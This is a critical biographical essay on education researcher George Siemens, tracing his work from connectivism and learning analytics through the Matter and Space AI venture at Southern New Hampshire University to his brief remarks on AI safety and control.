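In *Is Education Technology Losing Its Humanity?*, Siemens (2015) contrasted the technology he had worked with until then, which helped people find material and one another, with Knewton and Udacity, which required the learner "to become a component within their well-architected software system". In such a system, the software decides what comes next and the learner clicks. He argued that much of learning consists of making decisions, exploring side paths and working through confusion, and that a student who never has to do these things doesn't learn to do them. This objection follows directly from connectivism, since in 2004 he had already listed deciding as a way of learning. He also thought that cognitive ability was only a small factor in whether students succeed, so even a very accurate map of what a student knew would leave most of the problem unsolved.

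He proposed five tests for a technology: whether it encourages creativity, helps form the learner as a person, is fun, keeps teachers or other learners at the centre, and considers the whole learner.

Siemens is right that a student who only ever follows instructions gets no practice in directing her own learning. But textbooks and good human tutors also fix the order of the material, and nobody thinks they turn a student into a component. The risk depends on how much of her education works this way. An hour a week of well-chosen algebra exercises may leave her more time for exploring. Siemens offered no evidence on how Knewton's students did, and his own course the year before had included automated tutoring.

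Siemens did not really leave the field. Downes (2015), in *OLDaily*, took the post to mean that Siemens was giving up analytics for personal learning, and remarked that the Intel project sounded much like a programme of his own. Siemens was himself building a software model of the learner, but he objected to what companies put into such models and what they did with them. In 2017 he and his colleagues ran another open course on learning analytics, described in the University of Texas at Arlington's *UTA researchers offer massive open online course on using analytics* (2017).

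### The master's degree

Siemens and Justin Dellinger, one of the researchers on the two-path course, also developed an online master's degree in learning analytics. According to the University of Texas at Arlington's *UTA launches online graduate degree in learning analytics* (2021), the degree would open that autumn, ten years after the conference in Banff. Siemens told Sarlin that getting approval had taken him five years and a document of about 500 pages, which he offered as an example of how universities fail to keep pace with the subjects they teach. He didn't say who or what had held the degree up.

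He called the teaching method "computed curriculum". Staff would build a profile of each student, and once the student had mastered one area, the course would offer a different type of resource. As described, this is quite close to what Knewton sold. Siemens could answer that his profiles were meant to help teachers restructure the whole course around the depth of a student's learning, and that students worked with other people on real problems. Those differences would matter under his five tests, but they would depend on how staff ran the course, since the software could be much the same.

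### The centre in Adelaide

By then Siemens had been working in Australia for some years. By March 2018 he had moved from the University of Texas to the University of South Australia in Adelaide, according to Education Today's *Conference looks at big data, AI, the Internet of Things* (2018). There he became founding director of the Centre for Change and Complexity in Learning (C3L). A job notice in HERDSA's *HERSDA Notices 11 December 2019* (2019) confirms that he shared the post with Dawson for at least part of that time.

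The centre studied how human and artificial cognition interact and how this affects learning. Its staff took their methods from complexity science because they believed researchers can't understand education by studying its parts separately. This programme is rather vague, but Siemens described it more clearly in his 2019 talk in Dublin. He said somebody would have to break knowledge work into tasks, assign each to a person or a machine, and design the handovers between them. For example, a program might summarise a patient's history, and a nurse might decide whether the summary fits the patient. Researchers could then ask what the nurse needs to know to do her part well.

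In 2022, Siemens and six colleagues published *Human and Artificial Cognition*, and he was also part of a larger group that asked what capabilities learners would need in a world with AI. With grant funding, he took part in an evaluation of a COVID-19 training programme for the Geneva Learning Foundation and a study of skills gaps in advertising and design for the state's education minister.

### The "post-learning era"

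The Dublin talk was also his most ambitious statement of the period. Its title came from his son. Siemens had asked him whether all the bad news on his phone was depressing, and he answered, "I'm happy, but I'm not hopeful." Siemens took this as the mood of a generation that the economy, religion, technology and education had all let down, which is a lot to conclude from one conversation. He then argued in eight steps that the world was entering a "post-learning era":

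1. People learn constantly and can't avoid it.
2. They build institutions that suit the information technology of their time.
3. As information grew, they added encyclopedias, classification schemes and universities to store it and pass it on.
4. There is now so much of it that these methods look inadequate.
5. Data science and analytics developed to help organise it.
6. A more important development, artificial intelligence, has begun to overlap with human thinking.
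7. AI outperforms people at many learning tasks, so they must ask which kinds of thinking technology can't duplicate.
8. If machines can outlearn people, and have less trouble passing knowledge on, then humanity has to reconsider its relationship with learning.

Siemens said that in the new era technology would do traditional learning as well as people or better, and people would concentrate on sensemaking instead. He also said existing institutions would be inadequate. He had been more optimistic about universities in 2014, when he expected their number to grow and called it "quite a hopeful time".

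The argument fails between steps 7 and 8. Step 7 was hard to accept in 2019, when Siemens could point to programs that recognised cancerous tissue or won strategy games but conceded that AI had done little for education. Machines have improved so much since then that step 7 is now easy to accept. But even if a machine learns everything better than a person, it doesn't follow that the person has less reason to learn. That would follow only if people learned solely to perform tasks that a machine could do for them.

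Schools could probably drop a fair amount of that kind of learning, but Siemens gave other reasons to learn. In his foreword to the University of South Australia's *C3L Annual Report 2019*, he wrote that an educated population is "healthier, happier" as well as more productive. A program containing all medical knowledge does not give a patient that benefit unless she understands enough of its advice to act on it.

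A defender could say that this understanding is what Siemens meant by sensemaking. Sensemaking would then be a form of learning, as it was in his doctoral thesis, and it would require some knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows no chemistry can't tell whether an explanation of a reaction is coherent. Siemens made nearly the same point earlier in the talk, when he warned that people often believe they understand things they can't explain.

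It is harder to argue that people must keep learning to catch machines' mistakes, because as machines improve, fewer people will be able to correct them. So the case for human learning has to rest mainly on what it does for the learner, including helping her decide what she wants the machines to do. Step 8 then becomes a narrower claim about which subjects deserve the time. By 2026 Siemens was more cautious too. He told Sarlin that wisdom and judgment alone probably wouldn't get a graduate hired at Google, and that the graduate would also need technical skills.

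### "Beingness" and the forecasters

Siemens's answer to step 7 was "beingness", a concept he admitted was fuzzy. McNeal (2016), in *‘Our Technology Is Our Ideology’*, had already presented him as preoccupied with what it means to be human in a digital age. In Dublin he argued that education changes who people are more than what they know. In his view, becoming a doctor is more about taking on the profession's values and habits than acquiring its knowledge. He thought people's advantage over machines might lie in this kind of culture.

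Siemens used his own childhood to illustrate what technology takes away. He spent his first six years on a farm in Mexico, in a Mennonite community whose leaders considered technology sinful. When the family wanted noodle soup, they went to the coop, chose a chicken they had raised and killed it. He said that people who buy chicken tenders never see the chicken, just as people who post a cruel comment never see who it hurts.

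Siemens is right that a degree is more than a store of facts. But nobody becomes a doctor without learning a lot of medicine, so beingness gives people a reason to keep learning, which counts against the "post-learning" label. He also did not explain how a university would teach beingness or know that it had succeeded. He expected some people to resist the idea, seeing talk of morals and values as a "churchification" of higher education.

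Near the end, he asked the audience to admit that "we're mostly full of shit" about the future, and said that he and other keynote speakers were lucky when they got it right. Second Life hadn't changed higher education, although his own 2008 course had used it. He also recalled predictions that half of universities would close, or that only ten would survive.

The admission also applies to the post-learning era, which he had announced a few minutes earlier. But his record on AI is better than he gave himself credit for. In the same talk he predicted that AI would become a mainstay of daily life and that people would work and learn alongside artificial agents, and both have happened. His predictions about how this would affect institutions were less reliable.

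### GRAILE and SAIL

Siemens was also founding president of the Global Research Alliance for AI in Learning and Education (GRAILE). In 2023 he published the journal editorial *Empowering Learners for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with Gašević and Shazia Sadiq.

In October 2020 Siemens started SAIL (Sensemaking, AI, and Learning), a weekly newsletter on important developments in AI. In the second issue he called AI "clunky and concerning and at times, outright racist". The archive has only three issues from 2020 and then nothing until 30 May 2022, when he restarted the newsletter with a welcome to GRAILE's members. Over the following months he covered the image generator DALL-E, chatbots and AI writing tools. He published an issue on generative AI on 11 November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT brought the subject wide attention.

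### What became of his posts

Many online biographies of Siemens are out of date. His edX biography, for example, still lists him as both a professor of psychology at Arlington and co-director of the centre in Adelaide.

He was still the centre's director in August 2022, according to Technology Decisions' *Integrating online education into teaching* (2022). A later staff list, University of South Australia's *C3L Directors*, lists Maarten De Laat and Srecko Joksimovic as co-directors and Siemens as an ordinary member. The university has since merged into the new Adelaide University, where the same two men lead the centre. Adelaide University's *Centre for Change and Complexity in Learning* page doesn't include Siemens among the leaders. His personal profile, Adelaide University's *Prof George Siemens*, still gave his title as "Professor and Director" when an administrator updated it on 24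 December 2025. The centre's list is better evidence, because the title on the profile could easily have been copied from an older one. He most likely gave up the directorship after August 2022 and kept his professorship, at least formally, until the end of 2025.

The end of his time in Texas is harder to date. UTA still called him executive director of the LINK Lab in October 2017, but only professor of psychology in May 2021. He has probably left, since a newer biography, ASU+GSV Summit's *Dr. George Siemens*, mentions Arlington only in connection with the master's degree, and he spoke to Sarlin about teaching there in the past tense.

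## AI work at Southern New Hampshire University, 2023 to 2026

Within three months of ChatGPT's release, Siemens was telling universities to spend money on AI. On 26 February 2023, in SAIL's *Escalating Cognition, AI Lies, AGI, The Law is Coming for GAI*, he noted that OpenAI was charging $264,000 for a year's commitment to its new developer tools, and wrote that he would sign up "in a heartbeat" if he ran a university. He offered to bet small sums that in five years, universities then investing heavily in AI would be "well ahead of peers that don't" in students, completion and the quality of learners' experience.

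The bet ends in February 2028, and it will be hard to settle. Siemens didn't say how much investment counts as heavy. Rich universities can afford more AI and tend to graduate more of their students anyway, so a gap in completion rates wouldn't show that AI caused it. A fair test would compare universities that had similar budgets and results in 2023.

That May, in SAIL's *AI hype and the reality of systems change*, he predicted that AI would force a "re-architecting" of universities and probably of work. He acknowledged that a linguist friend thought he was overstating the change. He was by then close to getting a chance to try such a re-architecting himself.

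### From study team to company

Paul LeBlanc, president of Southern New Hampshire University (SNHU) since 2003, had turned a small regional institution into one with more than 225,000 online students. As he prepared to step down in the summer of 2024, he began assembling a small AI study team led by Siemens, according to Times Higher Education's *Online pioneers begin urgent pursuit of value from AI* (2024). The SAIL archive has an issue from 29 August 2023 with SNHU in its title, so he and Siemens were probably working together by then. They planned a "clean-sheet approach", redesigning higher education as if its current norms didn't exist. LeBlanc said he would distrust anyone, including himself, who claimed to know where this would lead.

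The study team grew into a company, Matter and Space. Its founders were Siemens, LeBlanc and Tanya Gamby, a clinical psychologist, and SNHU was the only investor. Sources differ on the company's early name. ASU+GSV Summit lists Siemens as co-founder, chief scientist and architect of "SNHU's Human Systems", which worked on AI's effects on learning and wellness, while EDUCAUSE's *Event Experience* lists him as chief scientist of SNHU's "Human Institute". Human Systems was very probably an earlier name for Matter and Space, because the backer, the subject and Siemens's role all match, but it is unclear when the name changed.

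Matter and Space launched publicly in April 2025 with a website and two films. Downes (2025) quoted Siemens's announcement of a "new learning operating system". No product was available yet, only a video of a question-and-answer chatbot called Elly. Siemens wrote in SAIL's *Transmutation, Assessment, Robots* (2025) that a first group of universities and companies would join in September, and broader, international partners in 2026. On 1 October, in SAIL's *Conference, Comet, Agents* (2025), he announced that the team had delivered a minimum viable product (MVP), a first version complete enough to give to users.

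### What the product was meant to do

Siemens described the design to Allison in *George Siemens on Why Universities Must Stop Outsourcing AI*, an interview from shortly after SNHU took over the company. The founders divided learning into three areas and expected AI to play a different role in each.

Universities already teach knowledge and skills, which are changing fastest, so AI would help learners keep up as jobs change. Human skills include working with others, communicating and pursuing a goal over time. Students mostly pick these up without being taught, and Siemens thought AI could reduce some of the friction and point out things they had missed. The third area, well-being, covers physical, mental and emotional health. He said that wearable devices might provide useful signals there, but that wellness would always need people.

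He was interested in well-being before the company existed. In SAIL's *We're not doing ok* (2023), he argued that technology had made students lonelier and more anxious, and that responding to this was, apart from AI, "the most important work of our generation".

The teaching method relied on what Siemens calls information transmutation, using a language model to turn existing material into another form. In May 2025 he gave the example of explaining AI to a farmer. A sentence or two in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything, is enough to change the whole explanation, and a similar change can adapt it to a student with ADHD. Siemens expected generic course content to become free for students, leaving information about the learner as the valuable part.

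Suppose a nurse is studying for a management degree. Software built on this plan could explain budgeting with examples from her ward, let her rehearse a difficult conversation with a colleague, and use data from her watch to detect that she had slept for four hours. The software needs little more than her job title to choose the examples, but helping with her sleep requires sleep data that many people would hesitate to give their university.

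### Watters's objection

In the launch video, Siemens said the company's goal was "to know our learners better than they've ever been known" by any institution. Watters recognised the ambition from Ben Wood of Columbia University, who in the 1920s wanted to gather as much data as possible on each student's knowledge, personality and intelligence, and from the more recent Knewton boasts that had provoked "Adios Ed Tech". She asked what had changed in ten years. The answer that the technology had improved didn't satisfy her, since people had been promising robot tutors for decades.

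The new goal doesn't quite contradict Siemens's 2015 objection to software that made students' decisions for them. An institution can know a great deal about a student without deciding for her, as a good tutor does. Siemens had also asked for technology that considers the whole learner, and building it requires learning more about her.

But much depends on who controls the data, and Siemens's statements on this are in tension. He told Allison that the company had studied how to compute a curriculum while preserving learners' agency and privacy. In the October 2025 issue of SAIL, however, he called learner data higher education's "most durable moat" in the traditional view of learning, though he thought community and social connection would last even longer. A moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy, and a university has this one only if it keeps the data, so Watters had good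 reason to be suspicious.

Watters also disliked the second film, a six-minute science fiction story in which a Lakota boy on the Pine Ridge Reservation gets an AI "copilot" in a pair of smart glasses. Siemens had wanted a "relentlessly optimistic vision" of AI helping people solve problems in their own communities. Sarah Eagle Heart, a two-time Emmy winner, helped lead the creative work. Watters pointed out that around 60 percent of homes on the reservation have no electricity, water or sewage systems, and that the film has no elders or teachers in it.

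### The move into the university

By December 2025 the company's website had disappeared, and its address led to SNHU's site. Matt Crosslin, who had led the study of Siemens's two-path course at Arlington, wrote a critical post about it. Downes (2025) replied that Crosslin had used the occasion to attack AI in general and Siemens in particular instead of finding out what had happened. He quoted Crosslin as writing that "we know what works in education: time, funding, nutrition, safety for all", and called this about as empty as a comment can get. Downes also said that Crosslin had argued in an earlier exchange that neither Siemens nor Downes was an instructional designer and that AI systems were mostly junk.

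Downes is sympathetic to Siemens and hostile to Crosslin, so his summary may leave out Crosslin's better arguments. It is also a little unfair, because Crosslin had reported LeBlanc's explanation on LinkedIn that SNHU was bringing the platform in-house. The claim that AI is mostly junk looks wrong now, but the list of what works has some substance and suggests a standard for the venture to meet. LeBlanc told Times Higher Education that when completion rates fell during the pandemic, SNHU's board moved millions of dollars into improving the ratio of advisers to students. An AI platform ought to help students more than spending the same money on advisers would.

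Siemens told Allison that the move made sense because SNHU was both the company's incubator and its investor. He said the university decided to take over the platform as the pilots matured, and that the work now was to deploy it internally and understand how students come to trust it. The plan in May had been to bring in outside partners and expand abroad, and by the end of the year the focus was on SNHU's own students. His account is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether SNHU wanted to keep a good product for itself or other institutions weren't interested enough.

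He called the pilots "promising" but gave Allison no results, and he reported none in his October announcement or when he spoke to Sarlin in 2026. People outside the project can't judge whether it worked without knowing how many students took part and whether they learned more or felt better than other students. Gamby now leads the work on the platform.

### Chief AI and innovation officer

Siemens told Sarlin that he joined SNHU "last year", meaning 2025. He had worked with LeBlanc's team since 2023, so he presumably meant that he joined the university's own leadership in 2025. In 2026, EDUCAUSE listed him as chief AI and innovation officer.

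Siemens began with the university's executives, because he thought people couldn't direct a technology they hadn't used. In his six-week course, Architect Your Work, they started with an ordinary chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, then set up projects, wrote reusable instructions for it, and finally organised their notes so that AI could use them. He wanted each of them to have one experience that amazed them and one that embarrassed them, such as sharing a document with a citation they hadn't checked.

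A second group, the senior leadership council, finished the course just before his interview with Sarlin. When he asked whether they would be disappointed to lose Claude, they emphatically said yes. One executive with about 35 years in higher education had told him the course was the most significant learning experience of her life. This praise was given to the colleague who taught the course, though, and wanting to keep Claude doesn't show that it improved their work.

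He is also involved in two groups that reach beyond SNHU. One of them, the Chief AI Officer Network, met in Boston in 2026, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google presented their plans for education. Its members range from elite research universities to community colleges. They want to influence the companies' products, share practical knowledge, such as what it costs to run many agents, and contribute to policy that puts learners' interests ahead of the companies'. They planned to meet next at Arizona State University in October 2026, with other events in Adelaide and Mexico.

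Siemens had started the Institute for Practical AI by the time of the 2026 interview. It brings together Stanford, Michigan, Minnesota, Georgetown and Adelaide universities to test whether AI tools do what their buyers expect. The institute could produce the kind of evidence that the Matter and Space pilots lacked, so it may prove the more useful of the two. Siemens seems to have had no news coverage since June 2026, so it is hard to say how far either group has got.

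### Building tools or renting them

Siemens thinks universities are leaving AI to the technology companies. He wrote in SAIL's *Broadening Learning, ELAI, Safetey, Regulation* in November 2023 that higher education was "not in the arena" and that training PhDs to work in big tech didn't amount to owning its future. Two months later, he told Times Higher Education that trying to answer how AI should shape universities was far better than "absorbing the answer that Big Tech offers me".

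He gave Allison his fullest argument for universities building AI systems. He said that universities together have enormous spending power but no shared idea of what they want from AI, so they rent systems that don't reflect their values and hand over control of their data. He said every university should be building, especially those whose students AI developers tend to treat as an afterthought, and that students should help make the decisions.

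Siemens must mean "building" the layer on top of a leading model, such as the tutor, the student records and the rules about what the model may see, rather than training the model itself. He had reported that Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, doubted that all the universities in the United States combined had enough computing power to train a ChatGPT. His executives learned on Claude, and the OpenAI deal he recommended in February 2023 was to rent access to a model. The top layer is a sensible place to build because a university's values mostly show up there, and the university could replace the model underneath with another company's.

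Development is still expensive. Matter and Space needed about two years and the backing of one of the country's largest universities to reach a first version. A small college can't do that alone. Siemens told Sarlin that many universities lack the in-house capability and that startups will probably have the fastest effect on them. His advice for most universities therefore amounts to building together, or at least bargaining together over what they buy.

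### Cognitive escalation

Siemens has used the term "cognitive escalation" since at least February 2023, when he advertised a GRAILE webinar on it. The idea is that people move up to more complex work as AI takes over simpler mental tasks. He contrasts it with the fear of "cognitive surrender", in which people let AI do their thinking and get worse at thinking. He said his executives were handing routine problems to AI and having bigger conversations.

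He also raised the best objection to it when he told Allison that "my concern is that this doesn't stop", because AI keeps advancing towards each new level people move up to. An analyst who no longer writes summaries might compare reports instead. When AI can do that, she might decide which questions to ask, and then AI starts proposing good questions.

Each move gives her some time, but whether it is enough depends on how long she needs to retrain. In 2026 Siemens predicted that within six to twelve months people would be watching agents do much of the digital work they now do themselves. A degree takes about four years, so if he is even roughly right, several levels of a student's future job could disappear before she graduates.

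Siemens also observed that AI had hurt entry-level programmers more than senior ones, who had become more valuable because they structure AI's inputs and check its outputs. But senior programmers learned these skills in junior jobs. He asked how universities could produce people with that expertise on the day they are hired, but didn't have an answer.

He suggests that the curriculum include analytical skills, history, engagement with different viewpoints, technical skills and creative work. He would also like every four-year graduate to have started a business and failed at it. He says that nobody can make intelligent predictions at the moment, and that anyone who proves right in three years will have been lucky.

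Siemens was more optimistic with Sarlin, saying people would move on to bigger and "quite possibly more human things". More human work is different from more advanced work. Caring for a sick parent isn't a more advanced version of writing reports, and people may want a person to do it even if a machine could. The idea therefore holds even if AI keeps taking on more advanced work, which may make escalation a poor career plan.

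### AI as a connector

Sarlin asked whether AI would become the central expert that connectivism had tried to do without. Siemens did not think so. When he taught 150 students in Texas, he knew his material but nothing about what each student wanted from it. People who use AI bring their own questions and context, which he said makes AI "more of a connector than a node in some regards". He compares it to his old RSS reader. An agent scans the morning's news on AI and education, and he then goes to the sources he wants.

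This extends his 2004 line about non-human appliances, but the comparison with RSS is too generous. An RSS reader delivered what bloggers of Siemens's choosing had written. An AI agent selects and rewrites, so it is closer to Downes's daily email, the favourite tool of the 2008 participants whom Fini surveyed. If people treat AI the same way, it will be a central source in practice, whatever its designers intend. Siemens sees some of this danger, since he warned against making AI the central node. He also said he keeps meaning to write about how AI changes learning theory, so connectivism does not yet have a version that accounts for AI.

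Siemens advises people to keep their knowledge in their own files. He dictates reflections at the end of each day into Obsidian, a note-taking program, and recommends saving meeting notes and one's best emails in a simple format that any AI system can read. He told Sarlin this was the single most important thing people could do. Universities do the opposite when they shut graduates out of their old course sites after a year or so. He wants students to leave with a record that AI agents can use for years.

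The evidence for this is mostly his own experience. But the approach would partly answer Watters's objection, because learners would hold their own detailed records and decide which systems could read them. It would also cost the university some of its competitive advantage.

### Assessment and the anti-AI movement

Siemens would let AI do a lot of assessment. A student might argue a case with an AI agent that questions her assumptions, and the conversation would show how she thinks. He told Allison that AI can assess well when it has a clear rubric, especially for feedback during a course, but that "high-stakes decisions should remain in human hands".

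Siemens said universities need to be intentional about the line between assistance and authority, but that line is harder to maintain than it sounds. If an AI system scores a student's twelve conversations and a lecturer turns the scores into a grade without reading any of the conversations, the system has made the decision, even though the lecturer signed it. Siemens hasn't said how much of the work the lecturer would have to read.

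In the same interview he predicted that opposition to AI would become one of the most powerful social movements of his lifetime. He said people would blame AI for lost jobs, rising costs and bad customer service, and that it is easy to hate because it seems to have a will of its own. He also blamed the leading companies for dwelling on the harm their products would do. He hopes AI will free people from dull work, much as machines freed many from hard labour on farms. He thinks some academic critics overlook this because their own jobs contain little drudgery.

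Siemens wondered how much of the criticism comes from people protecting their influence. Some of it may, but that doesn't make the critics' arguments wrong, and Siemens has a position to protect too. Talking to Sarlin, he accepted several of their points, including AI's environmental harm, early signs that companies are putting data centres in poorer areas, and an "uncomfortable plagiarism aspect" in how AI models gained their abilities.

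### AGI and safety

Siemens has commented only briefly on the dangers of advanced AI, mostly in a line or two beneath a link. In February 2023 OpenAI published its plans for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. Siemens responded in SAIL that, given the risks, the work should "hardly be under the watchful self-interest of a single company". In the same issue he wrote that he cares less about whether AI is sentient than about whether it moves people to think, since a book isn't sentient but can change his life.

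The safety section of SAIL's *ELAI recordings, AI Safety, Near term AI/learning* (October 2023) is almost entirely links and quotations, including OpenAI's announcement of a team to manage catastrophic risks. A week later, after twenty-eight countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a promise to cooperate on AI safety, Siemens called it "theatre", saying their militaries and intelligence services would go on building AI behind the scenes. He also linked to an article claiming that AGI had already arrived, but didn't argue the point. In May 2024 he titled an issue "OpenAI needs adult supervision".

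In May 2025, after a talk by Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, Siemens wrote in SAIL that he found it "slightly alarming (well, intensely terrifying)" that people so involved in developing AI, with no obvious financial motive, were warning that humanity might soon be unable to control it. Later that month, when Anthropic released Claude 4 with a warning that it might be more dangerous than earlier models, he joked in SAIL that "for now, a headline will do".

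Siemens has no developed position on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He has written about who should control AI's development, but not about how to make a powerful system controllable. His view on who should control it is mostly negative. He doesn't trust a single company with AGI, and he doesn't believe governments' promises. He trusts universities most, but he has asked them to build tools for their students and speak up for learners, not to supervise the labs.
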